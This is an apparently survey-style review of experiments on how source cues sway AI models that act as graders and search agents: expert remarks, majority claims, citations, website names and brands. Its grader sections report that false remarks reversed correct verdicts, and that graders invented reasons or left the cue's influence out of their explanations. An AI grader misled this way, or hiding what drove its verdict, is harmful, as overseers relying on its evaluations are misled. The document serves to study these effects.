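| A tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | | |
| Plain text announced in advance | | | 60 of 60 |

The information's effect on the model probably depended on whether the user had presented it as part of the task, and the kind of message may have made little difference. Tool results seemed to carry more authority in the first two studies, but the user had told the model to retrieve a particular record and the tool result was that record, while the assistant's statement was a passing remark. In the third study, the user announced both a tool result and a plain-text record and asked the model to inspect both, and the plain text worked every time.

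The third study can't show that the two are equally persuasive, because both had success rates at or near 100%. The results also varied over time, with the tool result's success rate halving between the first two studies, four days apart. Adopting the code wasn't clearly an error either, since most people would give the code in the record if it were the only record about the item and they had been told to consult it. In a separate run where the model could look the code up in a reliable source, it did so in all 144 trials and never adopted a false one.

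The "unchecked" mark didn't make the model adopt false codes less often. But when the record was correct, the model gave its code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the mark. The mark may not have caused this difference, because the marked record also contained nine more fields in a different order, and 12 trials are very few.

### AI models as graders

Developers often use AI models to grade the work of other AI models, and they sometimes use the grades to train new ones. A cue that sways a grader can therefore also affect the models trained on its grades. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of twelve biases in such graders. The graders chose the better of two answers to a question. To test for a bandwagon effect, the researchers added a statement that, for example, 90% of people preferred one of the answers. To test for authority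 bias, they added a citation of an invented source, such as a book, to an answer.

They also ran the same comparison twice without a cue, which shows how often a verdict changes by chance. These are the percentages of verdicts that stayed the same:

| Grader | No cue | Majority statement | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 68.8 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 63.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 79.1 | 78.7 |
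| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 79.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5 | 61.0 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4 | 71.0 | 77.9 |

The majority statement clearly affected every grader. It changed 39% of Claude 3.5's verdicts, compared with 8.5% that changed by chance. The size of the majority made little difference, so the graders may have been responding just to being told that one answer was more popular. The citation had a smaller effect on most graders, and for GPT-4 Turbo it was barely distinguishable from chance.

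These percentages don't show which way the verdicts changed. A grader that marked an answer down for a fake citation would count as affected, and so would one that marked it up because of the citation. A grader that can't look up the cited book can also reasonably give the citation some credit, because a real citation would be evidence for the answer.

All six graders are now old models. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether debate helps graders resist a similar majority statement. One model gave a verdict, a second criticised it, and the first could then revise it. When the first grader was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 72.8% of its verdicts on one set of answers were the same with and without the majority statement. After one round of debate, this fell to between 64.2% and 72.1%, depending on which model was the critic.

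Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies the bias, but they had encouraged the critic to disagree, and debate may make verdicts less predictable even without a cue. Consistency also fell after the first round in their tests of answer order, answer length and step-by-step reasoning, which fits a general increase in randomness. Repeating the debates with an unchanged prompt, as Ye and colleagues did for single graders, would show how much of the fall in consistency comes from the majority statement.

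### A false remark to a grader that can check

The graders in those tests could only read the answers. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested graders that could inspect the evidence. These graders had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a job, such as moving customer records into a database or fixing a fault in a program. They could read a log of the agent's work, query the database, open files and run code. Automatic tests provided the correct verdict.

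Each grader first judged every job three times without a remark, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a remark that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict, and took the majority of three more runs. If the grader had been right, the remark was false. If the grader had been wrong, the remark was true. Pooling the published counts over the five sets of jobs gives these results:

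| Grader | Correct verdicts that a false remark changed | Wrong verdicts that a true remark corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

The false remark could still change graders' verdicts when they had access to the evidence. On one set of database jobs, it changed 36 of Qwen3's 47 correct verdicts. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate grader without the remark, at 76.3%, but its accuracy fell to 62.3% with it. Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 75% because its gains and losses almost cancelled out.

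All four graders followed true remarks more often than false ones. This may be because checking the evidence partly protected them from the false ones, or because the jobs they had misjudged were closer calls, on which any remark would change more verdicts.

The graders often deferred to the remark even though they had just established the opposite. This is harder to defend than some deference to a real expert's review, which would have been sensible. For each harmful change, Brown and colleagues had three AI models, including Opus 4.7, compare the grader's work with and without the remark. They attributed 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and about 75% of Opus's to what they call over-trust, where the grader investigated as before, reached the same conclusion and then reversed its verdict. The other two graders more often stopped investigating too early or made up a reason.

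In one case, Sonnet graded an agent's transfer of 200 customer records. Without the remark, Sonnet confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 correctly and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the remark, Sonnet found the same 200 records and noted that they strongly indicated success, but failed the work with 70% confidence.

The two Claude graders also changed their verdicts more often on jobs they investigated for longer. Difficult jobs probably lead to both longer investigations and less certain verdicts, so the investigation itself may not have made the graders more susceptible.

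A further test with Sonnet measured how much the expert label contributed. Sonnet looked at failed jobs and marked which types of error they contained. It then read a note saying that the work contained every type on the list. When the note named a domain expert, Sonnet marked 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked. The figure was 69% for a reviewer, 62% when the note named nobody, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier AI grader. Most of the effect therefore came from the confident statement itself, as with the random person's endorsement in the tests by De Marez and colleagues, although the expert label strengthened it and the AI label weakened it.

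A weak remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work changed 8% of correct verdicts, while the expert's remark changed 26%. Some of that 8% may be chance, because each verdict was the majority of three runs, and on a close call the majority can change between sets of runs even without a remark.

### Whether graders' written reasons mention the cue

Graders usually explain their verdicts, but an explanation reveals a cue's influence only if it mentions the cue. Ye and colleagues found that graders favoured answers with citations, including fake ones, and gave the citations as a reason. But when the researchers told graders that an answer was a revised version, the scores changed while the reasons stayed much the same and never mentioned the revision.

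*The Silent Judge* (2025), by Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, examines shortcut bias that graders don't acknowledge. As Brown and colleagues summarise it, graders gave most credit to answers labelled as an expert's, less to those labelled as a human's and least to those labelled as an AI model's. The graders didn't acknowledge the labels in their reasons.

Models probably notice these cues even when they don't mention them in explaining a verdict. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for possible bias in grading material, both found the authority cue in 84% of cases. GPT-4 Turbo found the majority statement in 100% of cases and Claude 3.5 found it in 92%.

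The graders that could inspect the evidence behaved in both ways. For the 200 customer records, Sonnet wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence," so readers can see what went wrong. In another case, an agent had correctly sorted nine files by size, but the grader decided that the agent had probably worked in the wrong folder and cited the expert's verdict to support this invented problem.

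Other reasons look like ordinary strictness. One agent had to identify East Asian string instruments at the Metropolitan Museum in New York, and it called one of them a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. When the grader didn't see the remark, it looked this up and accepted the answer as close enough. It looked up the same facts when it did see the remark, but failed the answer for naming the instrument incorrectly. The explanation quoted in the study doesn't mention the expert.

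Comparing a run that includes the remark with one that doesn't is the only way to see its influence. A single pair can still mislead, because a grader's verdict may vary by chance. In the huqin case, the grader failed the answer in all three runs with the remark, but also in one of the three runs without it.

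## Search agents choosing between named websites

A search agent is an AI model that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and picks which ones to show or cite. Researchers have tested whether the names of websites and publishers affect its choices. These experiments measure which item an agent selects or which article it rates higher, not whether it judges a claim to be true. An agent can choose a hotel listing on Booking.com over one on Expedia even if it would judge both to be accurate. But an agent that checks a claim by searching has to choose which pages to rely on, so a preference for certain outlets can influence its verdict when the outlets disagree.

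### Equivalent articles under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of equivalent items labelled with different source names. For news, they had GPT-4o write two versions of each of 25 stories, then attached the names of 60 real outlets (20 left-leaning, 20 centrist and 20 right-leaning). The models acted as a news editor and chose the version that better met journalistic standards. The prompt described a good article as well written, informative and unbiased, but didn't mention accuracy.

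For research papers, the two versions were paraphrases of the same title and abstract, each labelled with a different journal or conference. For shopping, the product, price and description were the same and only the shop differed. If names made no difference, every source would win about half of its comparisons.

The researchers also asked the models which of two outlets had higher standards, without showing any articles. A model that ranked 60 outlets with perfect consistency would produce win rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. GPT-4.1 Mini's standard deviation was 29.0, so its ranking was almost perfectly consistent. When it had articles to compare, the standard deviation fell to 18.1, which suggests that the names still mattered a lot, but less than its direct answers implied.

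Very small models seemed to have weak preferences or none. For Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the spread between shops was zero. However, a model that always chose the first product would also show zero spread, because each shop appears equally often in both positions. Schuster and colleagues found that a strong position bias can hide a model's sensitivity to sources, which may have happened here.

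The models' preferences changed with the subject of the article or product, often sensibly, so they were not just applying one fixed ranking of prestige. They chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons for papers on health and medicine, but only 19% for papers on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. Some preferences were less sensible, such as ranking the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* above a specialist translation conference for papers on computational linguistics. News outlets' rankings varied less by subject, perhaps because most outlets cover a wide range of topics.

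### Handles and follower counts

A source's reputation can affect a model's choice only if the model can identify the source from its label. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred articles from Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the label gave the service's name. This fell to 53% when the label gave its X handle, @apfactcheck, and to 51% when it gave the address of its X page. The address of the service's own website caused no such drop. The model may not have connected the handle with the organisation, or it may have favoured published articles over social media posts.

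Tests that use outlets' full names may exaggerate how much an outlet's reputation helps it on X, where an AI fact-checker often sees a handle instead. Khan and colleagues also warn that someone could exploit a trusted outlet's reputation by choosing a similar handle, since models handled alternative names best when they resembled the original. The researchers didn't test imitation handles.

In another test, the researchers replaced the outlets' names with their follower counts. Some models preferred outlets with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked to rank them, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing between articles. In Schuster's study, by contrast, all 13 models tended to favour invented accounts with more followers.

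Khan and colleagues treat a preference for more followers as rational, which is debatable because a large following is weak evidence of good journalism. The models' response to an outlet's age is harder to defend, because they judged prestige differently depending on whether the age was given as "established in" a certain year or as the equivalent number of "years old". They were more consistent about the h5-index of journals and conferences, which is the largest number h such that h articles from the last five years have at least h citations each. All the models favoured venues with a higher h5-index, both when asked directly and when choosing papers.

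### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models selected right-leaning articles more often if they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

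An earlier study, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gives a sense of the size of this preference. Five models each answered 1,340 questions using one left-leaning and one right-leaning article about the same event, and cited the articles they used. The researchers calculated

(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations),

which ranged from 5.0% for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5 14B. Left-leaning articles therefore received between about 52.5 and 55.3% of the citations. After removing and swapping the outlets' names, the researchers concluded that the preference came mainly from the names. The models could identify an outlet's political leaning almost perfectly from its name, but did poorly with the text alone.

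Neither study shows that the preference is a mistake. Dai and colleagues had people compare 50 of the article pairs, and these raters judged the two articles equally relevant in 94% of cases. But equally relevant articles can differ in accuracy, and AllSides rates outlets' political leaning, not their reliability. A model might favour an outlet because of its politics, its reputation for accuracy, or both.

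### Measuring preference in real searches

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents cite websites that rank higher, on average, on the Tranco popularity list than the websites in their search results. This could be a preference for well-known sites. But results in an ordinary web search differ in more than the site's name, and popular sites might also have better answers or appear nearer the top.

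Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tried to rule out both explanations. They gave 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and several open-weight models, 4,822 requests for products, places to stay or academic papers. Each agent wrote its own search query and received up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. It could search again or select as many results as it liked, but couldn't open the pages.

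To find comparable results, the researchers broke each request into requirements, such as machine washable and under $50. Another language model then judged which requirements each result met, based on its title and extract with all source names removed. Two results from different websites formed a matched pair only if they met exactly the same requirements, not just the same number of them.

They dealt with position by rotating the results. Position can matter a great deal, as *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found with a shopping agent whose choices depended on a product's row and column on the page. (The agent was also much more likely to choose a product with an "Overall Pick" badge and slightly less likely to choose one marked "Sponsored".)

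If a search returns one result each from Amazon, Walmart and eBay, the agent sees the list three times, as Amazon–Walmart–eBay, eBay–Amazon–Walmart and Walmart–eBay–Amazon, so each result appears once in each position. To compare Amazon with Walmart in first place, the researchers use the runs where each comes first. Amazon wins if the agent selects the Amazon item when it is first but does not select the Walmart item when that is first. If the agent selects both or neither, they tie. The researchers repeat this for second and third place.

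A website's average over these comparisons would still depend on its rivals, since a site that mostly faces unpopular ones will look strong. Song and colleagues therefore use a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings and takes account of the strength of each opponent. It gives each site a rating β, with 0 for the average site, and converts the rating into a preference score:

score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν e^(β/2)).

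The number ν reflects how common ties are. For instance, if β is 0.6 and ν is 2, the site wins 33% of its comparisons with an average site, loses 18% and ties 49%. Its preference score is the win rate minus the loss rate, or 15 percentage points.

### Which websites the agents preferred

Every agent had preferred and dispreferred sources, meaning websites whose ratings were significantly above or below average, for all three kinds of request. These are the lowest and highest preference scores among the 12 agents for some common sites:

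| Request | Website | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Product | Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Product | eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Product | YouTube | −35 | −12 |
| Place to stay | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Place to stay | Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Place to stay | Facebook | −52 | −19 |
| Academic paper | arXiv | +16 | +34 |
| Academic paper | Medium | −26 | −5 |

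The agents mostly agreed on which sites they preferred. Among the four most common sites for each kind of request, Amazon and eBay were the only ones that some agents favored and another disfavored. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

Some of these preferences are probably reasonable, because the requirements leave out things that matter to the user. The researchers told the model that listed the requirements for academic papers never to include "is a paper", since every answer would be one. But the results also included posts on the blogging site Medium, Reddit threads and YouTube videos. A Medium post that explains a method can meet the same requirements as the arXiv paper that introduced it, although the user asked for papers. Similarly, a YouTube video about a shirt is less suitable for a user who wants to buy one.

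For places to stay, the researchers also left out wishes that are hard to verify, such as a quiet hotel or a good location. The agents still saw these wishes in the request and may have acted on them. The differences between similar sites are more informative. All 12 agents preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, which is also a general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

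### Worse items from preferred sources

A preference between equally good items does the user little harm. To see whether agents would also accept a worse item, Song and colleagues paired results that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better item met. They counted the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. These are the medians over the agents and kinds of request:

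| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the worse item won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

The first figure varied between 48% and 97%, and the last was never above 13%. In the middle row, the worse item sometimes won even without a strong preference between the sources. This may partly be because the model that judged the requirements made errors. It agreed with human annotators 85 to 89% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, so it probably misjudged some pairs. But it couldn't see the source names, so random errors can't explain the gap between 68% and 2%.

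The 68% applies only to cases where the preferred source had the worse item, which were a minority. In GPT-5.6 Luna's product searches, the preferred source had the worse item in 644 comparisons and the better item in 7,313. Leaving out ties may exaggerate the difference, but Song and colleagues also found more directly that preferred sites tended to have better items. Among the 20 most common sites for each agent, a site's preference score correlated with the share of requirements its items met, at 0.78 for products, 0.68 for papers and 0.60 for places to stay.

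A site's name was therefore useful evidence about its items. An agent that couldn't see which requirements an item met would be right to rely on the name. But these agents could read the same titles and extracts as the judge, so the name should have counted for much less.

The comparison also doesn't prove that the name caused the agent's choice. Amazon's product descriptions may be clearer than other sites' in ways the requirements don't capture. That would help Amazon win matched comparisons and so become a preferred source, but it would also help its slightly worse items win. The same problem affects the Medium posts and YouTube videos, because an agent may be right to choose a paper over a blog post that meets one more requirement.

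### Hiding, restoring and swapping the source

The researchers reran the same searches without the source names to isolate the names' effect. They first removed the web addresses and replaced source names in the titles and extracts with "the website". Then they restored the addresses, and finally the names in the text. They reran eleven of the agents, leaving out Gemini because it was too expensive.

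Restoring all the source information raised preferred sources' scores by an average of 5.8 percentage points and lowered dispreferred sources' scores by 5.9. In nine of the eleven agents, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of this change, so an agent can react strongly to a source that the text never mentions.

These changes are smaller than the typical preferences. Among the most common sites, the median score was +15 for preferred sources and −18 for dispreferred ones. So the names and addresses probably account for only part of the preference, and the rest may come from differences in the items or how the sites describe them.

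In a third intervention, the researchers swapped the sources. They took a matched pair of items, one from a preferred source and one from a dispreferred source, and masked all the names in the text, so that a web address was the only indication of each item's source. The agent had to choose one item when the addresses were correct and again when they were swapped, each time in both orders. Any consistent preference for one address therefore had to come from the address itself rather than the item's text or position.

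All 12 agents chose the item with the preferred address more often than the one with the other address. The gap ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products, from 9 to 21 for papers and from 3 to 24 for places to stay. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap, choosing the product with the preferred address 82% of the time and the one with the other address 18% of the time.

This is the study's clearest evidence that the source itself influences selection. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary search, because here the agent had to choose exactly one of two items that met the same requirements. An address can also be relevant information, since an agent can reasonably suspect that a product listed at youtube.com isn't for sale there.

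Brand names have a similar effect. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose from ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. Only one product had a real brand, and the models always recommended it. In *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), four models ranked five product pages, and the same page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. Rewriting the page without changing the facts made almost no difference. A shopper might also choose the familiar brand, because an unknown company's claims about its own products are harder to trust.

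### How training can create a preference

Khan and colleagues looked for the origin of the preferences in ten large collections of training text, counting the documents that mentioned both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News, for example, had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. This rules out only the simple explanation that models prefer outlets that appear more often with the phrase, because the counts don't separate praise from criticism.

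Post-training also seems to matter. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant and a DeepSeek model start from the same base model, but on the political news test, the standard deviation of the outlets' win rates was 19.0 points for Meta's model and 4.1 for DeepSeek's.

Song and colleagues tested one way that post-training could produce a preference. They invented three pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and used DPO to train three small models to choose the better of two products. The better product always met exactly one more requirement than the other, and only this difference determined which answer was marked as better. Kelto's name appeared on the better product in 80%, 50% or 20% of the 5,000 training pairs, depending on the version of the training.

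The researchers then tested the models on new pairs of products that met the same requirements. These are the average rates at which the models chose the target shop, meaning Kelto or its equivalent in the other two pairs:

| How often the target shop had the better product in training | How often models later chose it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 to 75% |
| 50% | 49 to 51% |
| 20% | 25 to 29% |

The models had never seen these shops before, so the preference must have come from their training. No one had rewarded them for choosing a shop. They had learned that the shop's name helped predict the right answer and kept using it when the products were equally good.

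In the 80% training, Kelto's name is four times as likely to appear on the better product as on the worse one, so it is evidence for a model that can't tell which product is better. Relying on the name becomes a problem when the descriptions could show which product is better, or if the shop's products later get worse. The experiment doesn't show how often relying on the name would lead a model to choose a worse product, because the test used only equally good ones.

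It also doesn't show that existing preferences arose this way. The correlation between sites' preference scores and the quality of their items fits this explanation, but the companies' actual training data might have contained different patterns. The same method can at least change existing preferences, since training on rebalanced examples can weaken one for Amazon.

Song's experiment may also explain why AlDahoul and Zaki couldn't trace OLMo-2's job gap to particular training examples. Training can create a preference for a name or label that happens to appear with right answers more often than with wrong ones, even if each example rewards the right answer for the right reason.

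### Filling in a missing price

A learned association can influence a choice most when information is missing. In one of Song's examples, a user wanted a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither search result showed a price. The agent chose Walmart's result over eBay's, reasoning that Walmart's typical prices made the shirt more likely to be within budget. In another case, the agent chose a rug from Home Depot partly because it expected the site to provide a clear price.

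To test whether missing prices contribute to the preference, the researchers added the same suitable price to both products in a pair. Five agents then had to choose between a product from a preferred shop and one from a dispreferred shop:

| Agent | Chose the preferred shop, original text | Chose the preferred shop, same price added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% |
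| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Tülu-3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% |

Adding the price weakened the preference in all five agents, which supports the idea that they use a shop's reputation to infer a missing price. Measured against an even split, the added price removed about three-quarters of Tülu-3 8B's preference and half of Llama 3.1 8B's, but only 6% of Qwen3.5 27B's. Something other than the missing price must explain most of Qwen's preference. It could be another assumption about the shop, such as better delivery, or a difference in the product descriptions, since each product stayed with its own shop in this test.

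Guessing a price from the shop's reputation is reasonable if the agent has no way to find the price. A person who could see only those two results might do the same. The agent would be wrong to treat the guess as the listed price, or to skip an easy check. Song's agents couldn't open the pages, so they had more to guess than an agent that can follow a link and read the price. Prompts that corrected the agents' assumptions about the shops had some effect, depending on the wording.

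## How the experiments separate a cue from the content

The missing-price test couldn't fully separate the effect of a shop's name from that of its product descriptions. Any study of source cues can run into this problem, because sources differ in what they publish. A hospital and a prankster post different claims, and a model may judge those claims differently because of their content, even if the source's identity has no effect.

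Researchers therefore want to know how much a judgement changes when the cue changes and the content doesn't. Averaged over many claims, this is

effect of the cue = average of (judgement with the cue − judgement without it).

The judgement can be a rating, a probability or a verdict, with "true" counted as 1 and "false" as 0. The effect of a badge is easier to measure in models than in people. A model can judge the same claim with and without the badge, starting afresh each time, whereas a person may remember the claim the second time.

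### When official accounts post easier claims

In an invented example, a model judges 400 posts, all of them true. Half come from official accounts and half from ordinary ones. Some claims are easy to recognise as true, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Others are hard, such as the year a country changed its limit on a food additive. The official accounts post mostly easy claims. This is how many posts the model calls true:

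| | Easy claims | Hard claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official accounts | 136 of 160 (85%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Ordinary accounts | 32 of 40 (80%) | 88 of 160 (55%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The raw gap is 20 percentage points, but official accounts lead by only 5 points on easy claims and by 5 on hard ones. The other 15 points arise because official accounts post more of the easy claims.

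A researcher who knew which claims were easy for a model could compare claims of similar difficulty. Song and colleagues did something similar when they matched search results that met the same requirements. But matching accounts only for recorded differences, and a claim can be hard for a model for reasons nobody has noticed.

Random reassignment isolates the effect of the accounts even if the researcher doesn't know what else contributes to the gap. If the researcher shuffles the accounts among the 400 posts, each kind of account will get about 100 easy claims and 100 hard ones. The model will then call about 145 of the 200 posts from official accounts true (85 easy and 60 hard), or 72.5%, compared with 135 of the 200 from ordinary accounts (80 easy and 55 hard), or 67.5%. The gap shrinks to the 5 points that the accounts cause.

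An average gain of 5 points for official accounts could mean a gain of 5 points on every claim, or 10 points on the harder half and none on the easier half. The second pattern would be more reasonable, because the model would be relying on the account only when it couldn't judge the claim itself.

### What each design rules out

The experiments use seven main designs, and some studies combine several of them:

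| Design | Example | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present or absent | Channel names, Huang and colleagues | Some accounts post harder claims | Whether the name conveyed authority or just hinted at the topic |
| Shuffled names | Channel names, Huang and colleagues | The name helped only with its own video | Which feature of the name mattered |
| Scaled numbers | View and like counts, Huang and colleagues | Popular videos have different content | Which count mattered, and whether the numbers were believable |
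| Invented sources and facts | Registries and users, Schuster and colleagues | The model remembered the source or the answer | Whether the preference causes mistakes |
| Minimal pairs | Posters' jobs, AlDahoul and Zaki | Anything else in the post or profile | What the model infers from the changed words |
| Swapped labels | Web addresses, Song and colleagues | One item had better text or a better position | Whether one label attracted the model or the other put it off |
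| Cue made uninformative | Expert answers, Bajaj and Tiganj | The cue really did point to the right answer | Whether following such cues works elsewhere |

Changing one cue often changes several things at once. In the popularity experiment, views, likes, shares and comments rose together, so the results can't show whether likes alone have any effect. A job title also suggests an income and an education. AlDahoul and Zaki limited this problem by giving each poster an education that was plausible for all four jobs.

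Shuffling can also create odd combinations, such as a cookware shop giving advice about vaccines. A model might then rate the advice as less credible because of the mismatch rather than the shop. When AlDahoul and Zaki generated random profiles, they drew job and education as a pair to keep each profile believable.

When an experiment swaps source labels, adding a neutral source can show whether the model favours one label or avoids the other. In their ordinary searches, Song and colleagues compared two cases. In the first, the better item came from a dispreferred source and the worse item from a neutral one. In the second, the better item came from a neutral source and the worse item from a preferred one. Most agents chose the worse item more often in the first case, so avoidance seems to have mattered more than attraction, although these searches didn't hold the items' text fixed.

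### Becoming more trusting or more discerning

A cue can make a model more likely to judge any claim true, or better at telling true claims from false ones. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately. It assumes that each claim gives the judge an impression of truth, which is stronger on average for true claims, and that the judge answers "true" when the impression exceeds a threshold.

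Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, apply the theory to people's judgements of misinformation. A true claim judged true is a hit, and a false claim judged true is a false alarm. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the standard measures are

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z is 0 for 50%, about 0.5 for 69% and about 1 for 84%. Sensitivity measures discernment, so a judge who can't tell true claims from false ones scores 0. The criterion is the threshold, and it is negative for a judge who leans towards "true" and positive for one who leans towards "false". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for these and related measures.

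Here are four invented cases:

| | True claims judged true | False claims judged true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Cue makes the model more trusting | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Cue makes the model more suspicious | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Cue makes the model more discerning | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |

If half the claims are true, the model is right 69% of the time without the cue and 67% of the time with it, whether the cue makes the model more trusting or more suspicious. The cue has only moved the model's threshold for judging a claim true, but a reader who looked at accuracy alone could conclude that the model had become slightly worse at recognising true claims.

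The table also shows why a test needs both true and false claims. With the cue, the suspicious model and the discerning model each accept 16% of the false claims, down from 31% without it. But the suspicious model now also rejects many more true claims, while the discerning model accepts more of them. The popularity experiment used only false videos, so its results can't distinguish between these changes.

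Research on people has the same problem. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, describe a test of videos that teach people to recognise manipulative techniques. Viewers got better at identifying the techniques, but every test statement contained one, so the test could not show whether the videos also led viewers to see manipulation in ordinary statements.

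### Why average ratings can mislead

Including true claims isn't enough if the researcher compares average ratings, because judges use rating scales differently. Higham moved from Canada, where the average undergraduate essay got about 70%, to the UK, where 62% was more typical. He had to lower his marks, although his opinion of the essays hadn't changed.

Higham and colleagues model a judge who rates claims from 1 to 7 and whose impressions of true and false claims are always one standard deviation apart (d′ = 1). When the judge uses the whole scale, true claims get an average rating 0.997 points higher than false ones. When the judge answers mostly 1 or 7, the difference grows to 2.180 points, although discernment is the same.

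The belief score in the Chinese video study is even more sensitive to this. The same judge would score about 23 when using the whole scale, but 69 when giving only 1s and 7s. A cue that only pushed a model towards extreme ratings could therefore triple its belief score.

Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect discernment. The area depends only on the order of the ratings, so it barely changes when a judge starts to prefer extreme numbers. It varied by only 0.019 across their three modelled cases, which also include a more cautious judge.

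### When a lower threshold is justified

*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third factor, myside bias, which makes people readier to accept claims that fit their views. Authority bias can similarly set too low a threshold for accepting claims from official accounts.

Some lowering is reasonable if official accounts really are more accurate. Suppose half of all claims are true, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the badge adds information that the claim itself doesn't contain. The best criterion for badged posts is then

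c = −ln(likelihood ratio of the badge) / d′.

For a badge with a ratio of 1.5, the best criterion is −0.41 when d′ is 1. The more trusting model in the table has a criterion of −0.5, so it relies on the badge slightly too much. When d′ is 2, the best criterion is only −0.20, because a judge who can learn more from the claim should rely less on the badge.

### Noise, controls and the order of the prompt

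A model's verdict can change even when the prompt doesn't. AlDahoul and Zaki submitted the Claude models' verdict prompts twice, which they hadn't planned to do, and the two runs agreed on 96 to 97% of verdicts. The other 3 to 4% changed by chance, which is more than the average effect of the poster's job. As in the gender experiment, the direction of verdict changes is therefore better evidence of a cue's effect than their number.

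A test of verification badges would also need to measure how much an irrelevant detail, such as the source's star sign, changes the AI's judgements. If a badge has no more effect than a star sign, the researcher shouldn't attribute the effect to the platform's verification.

The analysis can also create an apparent effect. Earlier in their project, AlDahoul and Zaki reasoned that a model that separates true from false more strongly might also show a larger job gap. One small model's discernment had grown about 2.5 times during training, so to correct for this they multiplied its job gap from before training by 2.5 and subtracted the result from the gap afterwards. This produced an apparent rise of 0.069 in doubt about lower-status posters. Without the correction, the rise was 0.011, and on new claims the gap fell by 0.007. The first two figures imply job gaps of about −0.04 before training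 and −0.03 after it, so the model favoured lower-status posters both times.

A positive control has to show an effect on the same measure as the main result. Even then, a large effect in the control doesn't prove that the test could detect a small one.

Order matters even when a model judges a single claim, because the cue can come before or after the claim. AlDahoul and Zaki describe the account before the post, while Huang and colleagues name the channel after the claim. A cue may have more influence in one position than the other, which could explain some of the differences between studies.

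### How many claims a test needs

Suppose a badge raises the share of claims a model calls true from 47.5% to 52.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,570 claims with a badge and another 1,570 without. If the model instead judges each claim both with and without the badge, and its verdict differs between the two versions for 10% of claims, about 310 claims are enough.

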